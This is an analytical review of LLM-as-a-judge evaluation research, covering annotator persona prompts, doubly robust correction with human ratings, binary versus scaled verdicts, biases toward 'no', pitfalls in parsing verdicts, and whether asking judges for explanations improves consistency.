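This may also explain some of the more favourable results in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, by Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026). They tested eight models on offensiveness labels from eight groups, such as Asian men and White women. Persona prompts usually predicted a group's labels better than the default prompt, but did worse for Hispanic women and made little difference for Black women and Native American men.

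The personas made the models call fewer posts offensive, the opposite of the usual shift in Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment. Both of Atil and colleagues' prompts set a very low bar by defining offensive posts as those that could offend anyone, and asking how one particular person would feel probably raised it. That would reduce the models' agreement most with Hispanic women, who called 65.4% of their posts offensive, the highest share of any group.

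Atil and colleagues got better results overall when they replaced the demographic label with a description of the group's values. Another model wrote this description from 14 posts the group had labelled. The best method was a small classifier that learned from each group's labels how to combine the answers to four prompts. Both methods needed real ratings from the group.

### Ten personas are not ten people

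Using one model to play many raters can also create false diversity. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B label 1,120 tweets about Brexit in the role of six people, including a Muslim migrant. The personas agreed with each other more than the six human raters did. The humans had an alpha of 0.35, while the personas had 0.81 at temperature zero and 0.58 at temperature 0.8, even though the extra randomness added disagreement unrelated to viewpoint.

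On a second data set of abusive conversations with chatbots, the human raters had an alpha of 0.65, and the personas' alphas ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Seven of the eight human raters resembled the same persona, and six of the eight personas resembled no human rater. Llama 2 is an old model, but *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* also found that, for most models, judges given a persona rated search results close to how the standard judge did.

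The judgments of separate models also overlap. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that on tasks about what a sentence implies, 32 models together reproduced the spread of human labels about as well as two to four people would. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), where judges predicted the results of website experiments, 16 votes from one judge provided about as much evidence as two independent votes. A six-to-four vote among ten personas therefore shouldn't carry the same statistical weight as a vote among ten people.

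### A rater's own examples and reasons

A person's earlier judgments may reveal more about them than a demographic profile does. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the dialogue research conference SIGDIAL 2026, tested this with 32 trained annotators. The annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and chose one response or "neutral". For each of these two tasks, 21 annotators made 100 judgments each, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks.

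The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. For each annotator and task, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as possible examples and tested the judge on the other 60. The prompt contained one, two, four or eight examples, with or without the annotator's reasons and a log of clicks and reading times. The judge first predicted whether the annotator had a preference and then, if so, which response they preferred.

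The table shows average accuracy over four models. Guessing would give 33.3%.

| What the judge received | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The annotator's choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and click log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Choices, reasons and click log | 46.9% | 51.0% |

The reasons helped most, and the click log made the results worse. The best overall set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, beat the same model without examples by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because He and colleagues picked this set-up from 64 after seeing the results.

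At least some of the gain came from using the rater's own examples, not just from showing the judge how people use the three labels. When the researchers swapped in examples from other annotators, average accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness.

The judge's performance was still modest. Where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted the right label only 36% to 37% of the time, barely better than guessing. The method also didn't reliably beat always predicting the annotator's most common label. Some annotators choose "neutral" far more often than others, and a judge can gain accuracy by learning that habit rather than the person's values.

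### Correcting personas with human ratings

Poor personas can still be useful if some human ratings are available to correct them. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating the average rating in a population that differs from the people who supplied the ratings. For example, a health chatbot's users may be mostly older women, while the available ratings come from young crowdworkers, some of whom skipped the most sensitive texts.

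The method has five steps:

1. Collect human ratings from the available raters, and record their characteristics and the texts they rated.
2. Have an LLM judge produce persona ratings for these raters and for a sample of raters and texts from the target population.
3. Train a model to predict the human rating from the rater's characteristics, the text and the persona rating.
4. Learn weights that give more influence to kinds of raters and texts that are rare in the human data but common in the target population, and to those whose ratings are often missing.
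5. Average the predictions for the target population, then add the weighted average error of the predictions on the human ratings.

As a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat{\alpha}_j\,(Y_j - \hat{\mu}_j)$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the predicted rating, $Y$ the human rating and $\hat{\alpha}$ the weight, which is zero when the rating is missing. $N_t$ is the size of the target sample and $N_s$ that of the human-rated sample. To avoid testing the models on their own training data, the researchers split the human data into parts, fit both models on all but one part, compute the correction on the part left out, and average the results.

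Suppose no ratings are missing, and half of the target population is young and half is old, but the human sample has 80 young raters and 20 old ones. Forty of the young raters (50%) and 14 of the old ones (70%) call a text harmful. The right answer for the target population is therefore 60%, but the plain average of the human ratings is 54%.

If the personas are so poor that the model predicts 70% for everyone, its average error is −0.20 for young raters and 0 for old ones. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for young raters and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for old ones. The correction is (80 × 0.625 × −0.20 + 20 × 2.5 × 0)/100 = −0.10, which lowers the estimate from 70% to the correct 60%.

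If the predictions were right instead, at 50% and 70%, the errors would average zero in each group, so even bad weights would do no harm. The method is called doubly robust because it still works if either the predictions or the weights are wrong. It fails if both are wrong. For example, with predictions of 70% for everyone and equal weights, the estimate would be 54%, the same as the plain average.

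The confidence intervals require a stricter condition, roughly that the error in the predictions multiplied by the error in the weights shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{N_t}$ as the samples grow. The predictions and weights can then both be somewhat inaccurate, as long as they are not both poor.

The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same text alike in both populations. This assumption could easily be wrong. If crowdworkers have grown used to offensive posts, a 60-year-old crowdworker may be more tolerant than a 60-year-old user of the chatbot, and weighting by age will not correct for that. The human sample must also contain some raters and texts of each relevant kind, because weighting cannot make up for a missing group.

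Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on fully synthetic data and on conversations from the PRISM and DICES data sets. Only the test on DICES, a safety data set, used real human ratings, with 25 for each of 300 conversations. For PRISM, GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings. In the main tests, the researchers made the persona ratings by adding controlled errors to these ratings, so they could vary the personas' quality.

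A 95% confidence interval should contain the true average 95% of the time. The table shows how often it did, averaged over the test conditions:

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the persona ratings | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the available human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier way to combine the two | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

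On DICES, which uses a scale from 1 to 4, the persona average was off by 0.34 points, the average of the unrepresentative human ratings by 0.10 and the doubly robust estimate by 0.02. The persona average did badly partly because the researchers had added the errors themselves, so it is more informative that the correction removed most of the error.

Poor personas still weakened the method. In theory, its intervals can be valid whatever the quality of the personas, but on PRISM and DICES they reached the promised coverage only when persona ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.65 or higher. On DICES, the correlation for real persona ratings was only 0.43 with GPT-5 and 0.23 with GPT-4o mini. With every model tested, the doubly robust intervals still contained the true average much more often than RePPI's, and they contained it more often when the personas were better.

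## Asking for true or false instead of a score

Badshah and Sajjad chose a true-or-false verdict partly to minimise subjective interpretation, and the idea is still common. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes yes-or-no checks as eliminating ambiguity "at its root". A binary verdict removes disagreement over points on a scale, but each judge still applies its own acceptance threshold.

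### The same ranking with a different cut-off

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Communist Manifesto* and when it came out, and the reference answer is "Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, 1848". Two judges assess five candidate answers:

| Candidate answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, 1848 | True | True |
| Marx and Engels, in the late 1840s | False | True |
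| Karl Marx, 1848 | False | True |
| Karl Marx, 1867 | False | False |
| Vladimir Lenin, 1917 | False | False |

Both judges would rank the answers in this order, from best to worst. They differ only in their acceptance thresholds. Judge A accepts only a complete and exact answer, while judge B accepts one that is mostly right. Their pass rates are 20% and 60%, and Cohen's kappa between them is only 0.29.

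Similarly, in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners marked an essay that reached the right conclusions but did not name a section of the law it relied on. Two gave partial credit for the unnamed section and awarded 7 and 8, while the third gave the essay 1. The marking rules allowed both readings. A pass-or-fail mark would have removed the difference between 7 and 8, but probably not the much more important one between 1 and 7.

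LLM judges with binary verdicts can also be too lenient or too strict. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested strict pass-or-fail prompts on university-level proofs, and some judges, including Llama 4 Maverick, still accepted many proofs that people had rejected. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers questions about statutes, the judge was stricter than people: it accepted 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while people accepted 72.0%. It rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts because they weren't specific enough.

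### Does a binary verdict improve agreement?

The strongest evidence for binary grading comes from *ResearchRubrics* (2025), in which judges checked research reports against written criteria. Their agreement with people (macro F1) was 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The researchers concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

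However, agreement by chance is more likely with fewer labels. If all labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. The typical two-label score of 0.74 would then be about half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the typical three-label score of 0.55 about a third of the way. Binary grading still does better after this adjustment, but by less than the raw gap of roughly 20 points.

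*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but on weaker evidence. Its judges could give 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers then converted the results to a binary scale. This changed the ranking of the judges almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.03. However, the conversion counted every 0.5 as a correct verdict, which favored the judges that gave 0.5 most often, so the result does not show how the judges would have ranked if the prompt had required a true-or-false verdict.

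In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024) had four 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-3.5 rate responses five times each on several scales. For every model except Mistral, yes-or-no answers were less consistent across repeats than scores from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Part of this difference may come from the measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat a 4 and a 5 as a small disagreement but treats "yes" and "no" as a complete one. The models are also old, so the result mainly shows that a binary format doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

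Scores are not very stable either. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common rating of the same response.

Splitting a broad question into narrow ones seems to help more than limiting the answer to two options. *SCALES* (2026) replaces one broad judgment with a checklist of yes-or-no questions and reports better agreement and self-consistency. But *OpenBioRQ* (2026) raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82 with a fixed checklist that allowed three marks per item (met, partly met or not met), so its gain can't come from a binary format.

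### Less support when the answer is yes or no

Changing the format can also change which way a model leans. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 210 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". Each model answered as a survey respondent with a given profile, either with a rating from 0 to 10 or with "yes" for support and "no" for opposition. Ratings above 5 counted as support, and ratings of exactly 5 were assigned to support or opposition at random.

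Support fell from 74.5% on the scale to 60.7% with yes or no. The models might have disliked the word "yes", or they might have been readier to oppose the statements whenever they had only two options. To separate these explanations, Lu and colleagues replaced the words with digits and then swapped the digits:

| Answer format | Share supporting the statement |
|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
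| "Yes" means support | 60.7% |
| 1 means support, 0 means oppose | 65.7% |
| 0 means support, 1 means oppose | 58.7% |

A dislike of "yes" can't explain lower support when the answers are digits. A preference for the digit 0 would have lowered support in one digit version and raised it in the other, but support was below 74.5% in both. The models therefore leaned towards opposition itself. (Llama 3.3 70B was an exception when 0 meant support.)

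The models did not necessarily contradict themselves. This analysis counts a rating of 6 as support, but a model may reasonably answer "yes" only when support is stronger than that. In that case, the binary question would have a higher threshold than the midpoint of the scale, and neither format would be wrong.

The second experiment used 213 news headlines that people had already rated from negative to positive. The models rated 39.9% of the headlines positive on a six-point scale, but only 24.6% when they had to answer with the neutral letters K and L. Lu and colleagues alternated which letter meant positive, so a preference for one letter can't explain the drop. Compared with the human ratings, the six-point ratings showed no clear overall bias, but the binary answers were too negative.

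The models in this experiment also favored the answer "no". They gave it 76.8% of the time when asked whether a headline was positive and 59.3% of the time when asked whether it was negative. If every headline is one or the other, these shares should add up to 100%, but they add up to 136%.

In both experiments the models were imitating survey respondents, so the size of the effect may not carry over to judging whether an answer matches a reference. The experiments do show that a pass rate from a binary prompt is not interchangeable with the share of scores above the midpoint.

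### Do models generally prefer "no"?

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concludes that models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions in English. Five models answered questions about legal texts, first by choosing between two options, such as "valid" and "void", and then by answering yes or no. With GPT-4o, the number of answers equivalent to "void" rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394 when the question became "Is this clause valid?", to which "no" means "void". All five models shifted towards "no" in English, but there was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

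Braun then asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the clause was valid, so that "no" now meant "valid". All five models said "no" less often than they had originally chosen "valid". GPT-4o, for example, had chosen "valid" 2,129 times but said "no" only 1,476 times. This fits a tendency to disagree with the statement better than a preference for the word "no", and it agrees with Lu and colleagues' first experiment. Braun infers a preference for "no" because four of the models said it more often than they had originally chosen "void", but "void" is the wrong comparison when "no" means "valid". "Valid" always came first in the original question, so a preference for the first option may have exaggerated the shift.

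Newer models differ in which answer they lean toward. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. Fourteen models were more accurate when the right answer was "no", and 15 were more accurate when it was "yes".

Whether a model leaned towards "yes" or "no" also depended on how the question was phrased. On plain questions, Claude Opus 4.7 barely leaned either way, with 89.2% accuracy when the answer was "yes" and 87.0% when it was "no". On negated questions, such as "Is it false that...?", it leaned towards "no", with 76.2% accuracy when the answer was "no" and 24.8% when it was "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards "yes" on plain questions, with 99.4% accuracy when the answer was "yes" and 64.8% when it was "no". The "yes"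 and "no" questions tested different inferences, so some of these gaps may reflect differences in difficulty rather than a lean towards one answer.

Across the models, accuracy was 71.0% for "Is it true that...?", 58.4% for "Is it false that...?" and 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?" The models had little or no chance to reason before answering, so judges that reason first may do better. Still, it seems safer to ask a judge whether an answer is correct than whether it is incorrect. A judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates will show whether it leans toward accepting or rejecting answers.

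### How many points should a scale have?

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. None of the scales was binary, and raters could use fractions on all of them, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about true-or-false verdicts.

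The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater scores everything higher than another. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale.

Agreement was only slightly higher on the 0 to 5 scale than on the 0 to 100 scale, and not on every benchmark. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale. Agreement also did not rise or fall steadily with the number of points, so there is no trend for predicting agreement on a two-point scale such as true or false.

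The type of task made much more difference than the scale. This table shows how reliable the human and model panels were on the 0-to-5 scale:

| Benchmark | Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 |
| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.632 |
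| SummEval | Summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 |

Li and colleagues classify the first two tasks as relatively objective and the last two as subjective. The comparison somewhat favours people, because averaging twelve raters gives a steadier result than averaging six. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, six people would have reached about 0.82 on MT-Bench, still well above the models' 0.632.

On subjective tasks, individual models also changed their judgments more from one scale to another. With the three scales converted to a common range, a model's agreement with itself averaged 0.949 on ToxiGen and 0.740 on MT-Bench. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's scores on one scale predict its scores on another, let alone where it would draw the line between true and false.

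### When scores contradict comparisons

A scale with few points produces many ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang and colleagues) attributes the contradictions between scores and comparisons mainly to this, because a five-point scale forces answers of different quality into the same score.

Their remedy uses the probability that the judge model assigns to each possible score, instead of only the score it prints. The final score is the weighted average

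$$S = \sum_s s\,P(s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of score $s$. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The likeliest score is 4 for both, but the weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

Wang and colleagues also had the judge score out of 100 before converting the result to a five-point scale. The share of contradictory pairs fell from 23.32% to 14.89% with Llama-3.1-70B and from 27.95% to 22.60% with GPT-4o. Some of the improvement doesn't reflect better judgment. A tie in scores counts as a contradiction whenever the comparison has a winner, so breaking ties at random would remove about half of those contradictions.

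Ties would be far more common on a binary scale, which TrustJudge did not test. If a judge accepts half of all answers, two randomly chosen answers get the same verdict 50% of the time, and this rises to 82% if it accepts 90% of answers. A binary verdict is therefore a poor way to rank answers that are nearly all acceptable.

Probabilities could also recover some of the detail that a binary verdict loses. A judge might print "true" for two answers while giving "true" a probability of 95% for one and 55% for the other. This works only if the program reads the probabilities at the point where the judge decides.

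### Reading the verdict

A program usually has to find the verdict in the judge's text, and it can get this wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the program searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every negative verdict as positive. The researchers noticed because a model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to have answered every TriviaQA question correctly. They fixed the error by searching for whole words and checking for "INCORRECT" first. Neither "true" nor "false" contains the other, but a program that searches the whole text may still pick up "true" from the explanation.

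In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's verdicts were missing because the judge reached its length limit before writing them. Counting missing verdicts as "false" lowers the pass rate for a reason unrelated to the answers, while dropping them removes the cases on which the judge wrote most.

Laddha and colleagues used six search rules in SLMJury to find each judge's verdict, starting with a marked box and ending with the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. An unreadable verdict earned no credit for accuracy. Some of the drop in accuracy under strict or lenient personas may therefore come from badly formatted verdicts rather than wrong ones.

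A program can compare the model's probabilities for its first token (a word or part of a word) and take whichever permitted label is more probable, instead of searching the text for a verdict. This takes little compute and always produces a verdict, even if the model was about to write something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli tested this method in October 2026 in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, using five open-weight judges with at most 8 billion parameters. The judges compared pairs of answers and had to reply with a single character.

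On JudgeBench, three Qwen3 judges would have started their replies with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, depending on the model and the labels. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was below 3%. On 924 pairs where a Qwen3 judge would have done this, swapping the order of the two answers reversed the choice read from the first token 89.7% of the time. When the judge could write a full reply, the swap reversed its choice 47.5% of the time. Nearly all the extra reversals came from the first-token method selecting whichever answer appeared first.

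The method hardly changed measured accuracy, which moved by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. The judges performed close to chance on these pairs with either method. A developer would miss the problem by checking only accuracy and overstate it by measuring position bias. Even when a judge opened with a verdict, its reasoning then led to the other answer on up to 5.5% of the pairs checked.

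Villuri and colleagues studied only comparisons of two answers. This error can't occur in the same form when a model judges a single answer true or false, because there is no second answer to swap it with. Forcing the first token might instead favour one of the labels, but they did not test this.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends making the judge fill in a fixed form, which prevents unreadable verdicts. If the judge needs to reason first, the form should leave room for that before the verdict. But the verdict's probability is then a poor measure of how close the decision was because, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out, the judge has already decided in its reasoning and only copies the result into the verdict field.

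### When true or false is enough

A binary verdict suits short factual answers with a complete reference, where few answers fall near the threshold. It also suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a response, if the prompt defines what counts as a yes. In the *Manifesto* example, the prompt could state whether a correct answer must include both authors and the exact year. The reference for the *Crossed* question is incomplete, which would cause the same problem for a score as for a verdict.

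For partly correct work, it may be better to collect scores and choose the cut-off afterwards. The judges in *RefGrader* (2025) scored mathematical proofs from 0 to 7 and were too generous with incomplete ones. A cut-off of 5 still separated correct proofs from the rest well, because most of the inflated scores were below it. A developer who has scores can compare several cut-offs against human labels without running the judge again, which is not possible with only "true" and "false" answers.

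A true-or-false verdict discards too much information when the aim is to rank good answers, track small improvements or record reasonable disagreement. For subjective tasks, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) suggest adding a "maybe" option for items where both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one human rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

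## Asking for a brief justification

The minimal prompt also asks the judge for a brief explanation, because a bare "true" or "false" gives a developer no reasoning to check. The explanation might improve the verdict by making the judge work through its reasons, and it might show why the judge reached that verdict. The first benefit depends heavily on whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict.

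### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. Let $x$ be the prompt, $v$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. A judge that gives its verdict first picks $v$ with probability $P(v \mid x)$ and only then writes $e$. The explanation cannot affect the verdict because it does not exist yet. When the explanation comes first, the probability of a verdict is an average over all the explanations the judge might write:

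$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, e)$$

Suppose a candidate answer contains a wrong date, and a judge that answers immediately has a 60% chance of accepting it. If the judge explains first, 70% of its explanations identify the error, and it then accepts the answer only 5% of the time. The other 30% miss the error, and it then accepts the answer 90% of the time. The overall chance of acceptance falls to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 31%. However, a mistake in the explanation can also lead the judge to reject a correct answer.

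The request for an explanation is part of $x$, so it can change the verdict even when the explanation comes after it. Perhaps a model asked for an explanation is more likely to give the verdict a careful grader would give, but this is a guess.

Badshah and Sajjad ask for the verdict before the explanation, whereas Zheng and colleagues' default templates reverse that order. Prompts that assign nearly the same role and request the same short explanation can therefore work quite differently.

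Reasoning models blur this distinction because they write out their reasoning before they start the reply. Even a verdict that opens the reply comes after that reasoning, and the brief explanation below it is at best a summary. These models also need enough tokens to finish. Laddha and colleagues could not test three reasoning versions of Phi-4 with a limit of ten tokens, because the models used all ten before reaching a verdict.

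### GPT-3.5 with and without explanations

Badshah and Sajjad (2025) tested the effect of explanations separately, with GPT-3.5 judging answers by Mistral 7B. The judge either replied only "True" or "False" or explained its reasoning before giving its verdict. Without explanations, 13% of the verdicts changed when the judge assessed the same answers again, and Cohen's kappa with the human annotators was 0.72, down from 0.95 with explanations.

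The drop in kappa from 0.95 to 0.72 is large. If people accepted 40% of the answers, as they did for Mistral's HotpotQA answers in the main experiment, a kappa of 0.95 means about 2 wrong verdicts per 100 and 0.72 means about 13. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, even with only 100 answers.

The starting kappa of 0.95 is inconsistent with the main experiment, however, where GPT-3.5's kappa for Mistral's answers ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 depending on the question set. Badshah and Sajjad may have quoted macro F1 by mistake, since it was 0.951 on HotpotQA, or they may have used an easier sample. If the true starting kappa was 0.90, the drop is 0.18 rather than 0.23.

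The 13% is also surprising at temperature zero. Small numerical differences between runs can still change the answer when two options are almost equally likely, but they have little chance to build up in a one-word reply. Either GPT-3.5 was close to undecided on at least one answer in eight, or something else differed between the runs.

The condition with explanations also reverses the order of the main template, which puts the decision first. In another test, Badshah and Sajjad compared the two orders directly and found no significant difference in accuracy or agreement, which contradicts the natural reading that explanations helped because they came first.

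If both results are right, asking for an explanation helped even when the judge gave its verdict first, so the benefit would come from the request alone. But Badshah and Sajjad give no figures for the comparison of the two orders, and a small test can easily miss a moderate difference. With 100 answers, for example, a change that corrected seven verdicts and made two correct ones wrong would not be statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that GPT-3.5 did worse when it could write only one word, but these tests don't establish why.

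### The earlier test found almost no difference

Badshah and Sajjad had already tried removing the explanation in 2024, using 100 of Mistral 7B's answers to TruthfulQA questions. The alternative to the main template told the judge to choose only "True" or only "False". The table shows each judge's kappa with the human majority:

| Judge | Verdict, then explanation | Only true or false |
|---|---|---|
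| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Majority of the three | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Llama's drop of 0.06 corresponds to about three answers out of 100. GPT-3.5, whose agreement fell so much in the 2025 test, did very slightly better without the explanation.

The two tests may disagree because they placed the explanation differently. In the 2024 test it came after the verdict, so the judge could not have used it to decide. The 2025 test put the reasoning first, and removing it meant the judge gave a verdict without working through the comparison. This account fits how models generate text, but I am not convinced, because the direct comparison of the two orders found little difference.

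The questions also differed. Reasoning does not help a judge compare an answer with a TruthfulQA reference such as "I have no comment". On HotpotQA, the judge mostly has to check whether two short answers match, and writing out the comparison could prevent careless mistakes.

The 2024 sample is also too small to support firm conclusions. A kappa of about 0.70 from 100 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.14. A third prompt, which also asked for no explanation, was identical to the true-or-false version except that it left out the word "only", and it gave kappas of 0.58 to 0.66. Since that change could come from one word or from chance, a difference of 0.06 is weak evidence about the effect of explanations.

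### Newer judges comparing pairs of answers

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, with 13 models comparing answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and each model judged all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were much closer in quality.

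The main prompt was an "impartial judge" prompt that asked for an explanation and then a verdict. A second version told the judge to give its verdict directly. The table shows how often a judge's two verdicts on the same pair were inconsistent, in per cent, for seven of the judges and for the average of all 13:

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, direct | Hard, explained | Hard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
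| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| Average of 13 | 14.7 | 16.6 | 41.3 | 43.6 |

On the easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent when they gave no explanation. Most of the changes were small, and Llama-3.1-8B alone accounts for more than half of the rise in average inconsistency. On the hard pairs, seven judges became less consistent and six more consistent.

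DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini gained most from dropping the explanation, though they were among the three least consistent judges when they gave one. GPT-5-Chat became slightly worse without it. These results only partly fit Feng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models need the explanation on hard pairs, while top models can do without it or even improve.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both reason before they reply, so the direct prompt removed the written explanation but not the reasoning. Their inconsistency changed by less than three points on either set, as one would expect if consistency depended mostly on the reasoning. Feng and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with adjustable reasoning, became more consistent as they raised its reasoning effort. The next section covers a test in which reasoning effort made no difference.

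Feng and colleagues also checked whether the answer with the higher single score won the direct comparison. Removing explanations lowered this agreement for nine of the 13 judges on the easy set but raised it for nine on the hard set. An explanation therefore doesn't reliably make a judge's scores agree with its comparisons when the answers are close.

One possible reason is that a judge can use different criteria each time it justifies a verdict, perhaps favouring the more detailed answer in one pair and the more concise answer in the next. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1% in relative terms. Fixing the criteria in advance may improve consistency more than asking for a new justification each time.

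All of these figures measure consistency when the order changes, not whether the explanations made the verdicts more accurate. They also come from comparisons rather than true-or-false verdicts.

### Ten tokens or 8,192

SLMJury measured accuracy on single answers, comparing ten-token verdicts with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Laddha and colleagues could run 13 of their 16 small models both ways. The short verdicts were more accurate for eight of those 13 models on mathematics, while the reasoned verdicts were more accurate for eight on general tasks, such as common-sense questions.

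The largest gain from reasoning was on WinoGrande, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Qwen3-4B's accuracy as a judge rose from 71.4% to 94.6%. On mathematics, some judges did better with short verdicts, by 2 to 7 points on individual data sets.

Laddha and colleagues attribute the split to the task, since checking a number against a reference is quick, whereas common-sense questions need thought. That makes sense for a judge without a reference answer, but these judges had one and did not need to solve the WinoGrande sentences themselves. They may instead have needed the extra space to work out which option the candidate finally chose.

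They also say that the task, rather than the model's ability, determines whether reasoning helps. Their overall results suggest that ability matters too:

| Judge | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% | 87.2% |

All four judges that scored above 88% with short verdicts did worse when they reasoned, while six of the seven that scored below 85% did better. Reasoning seems to have helped judges that could not do the comparison in one step, but given the others more chances to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

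The two conditions differed in more than length. The short prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer. That is good advice when a reference is available, and it may explain part of the short prompt's success on mathematics. The Qwen3 models also ran at temperature zero for short verdicts and 0.6 for reasoned ones, so their reasoned verdicts were more random.

Whether reasoning improved the scoring of open-ended answers depended on what the scores were compared with. On 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two much larger models, compared with 0.21 for the ordinary Phi-4. On news summaries, the ordinary Phi-4's scores correlated slightly better with human scores, at 0.52 against 0.48. The two versions also differ in training, so the extra reasoning may not fully explain these differences.

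None of this is a direct test of brief justifications. A justification of a sentence or two before the verdict falls somewhere between the two conditions, and Laddha and colleagues did not test intermediate lengths.

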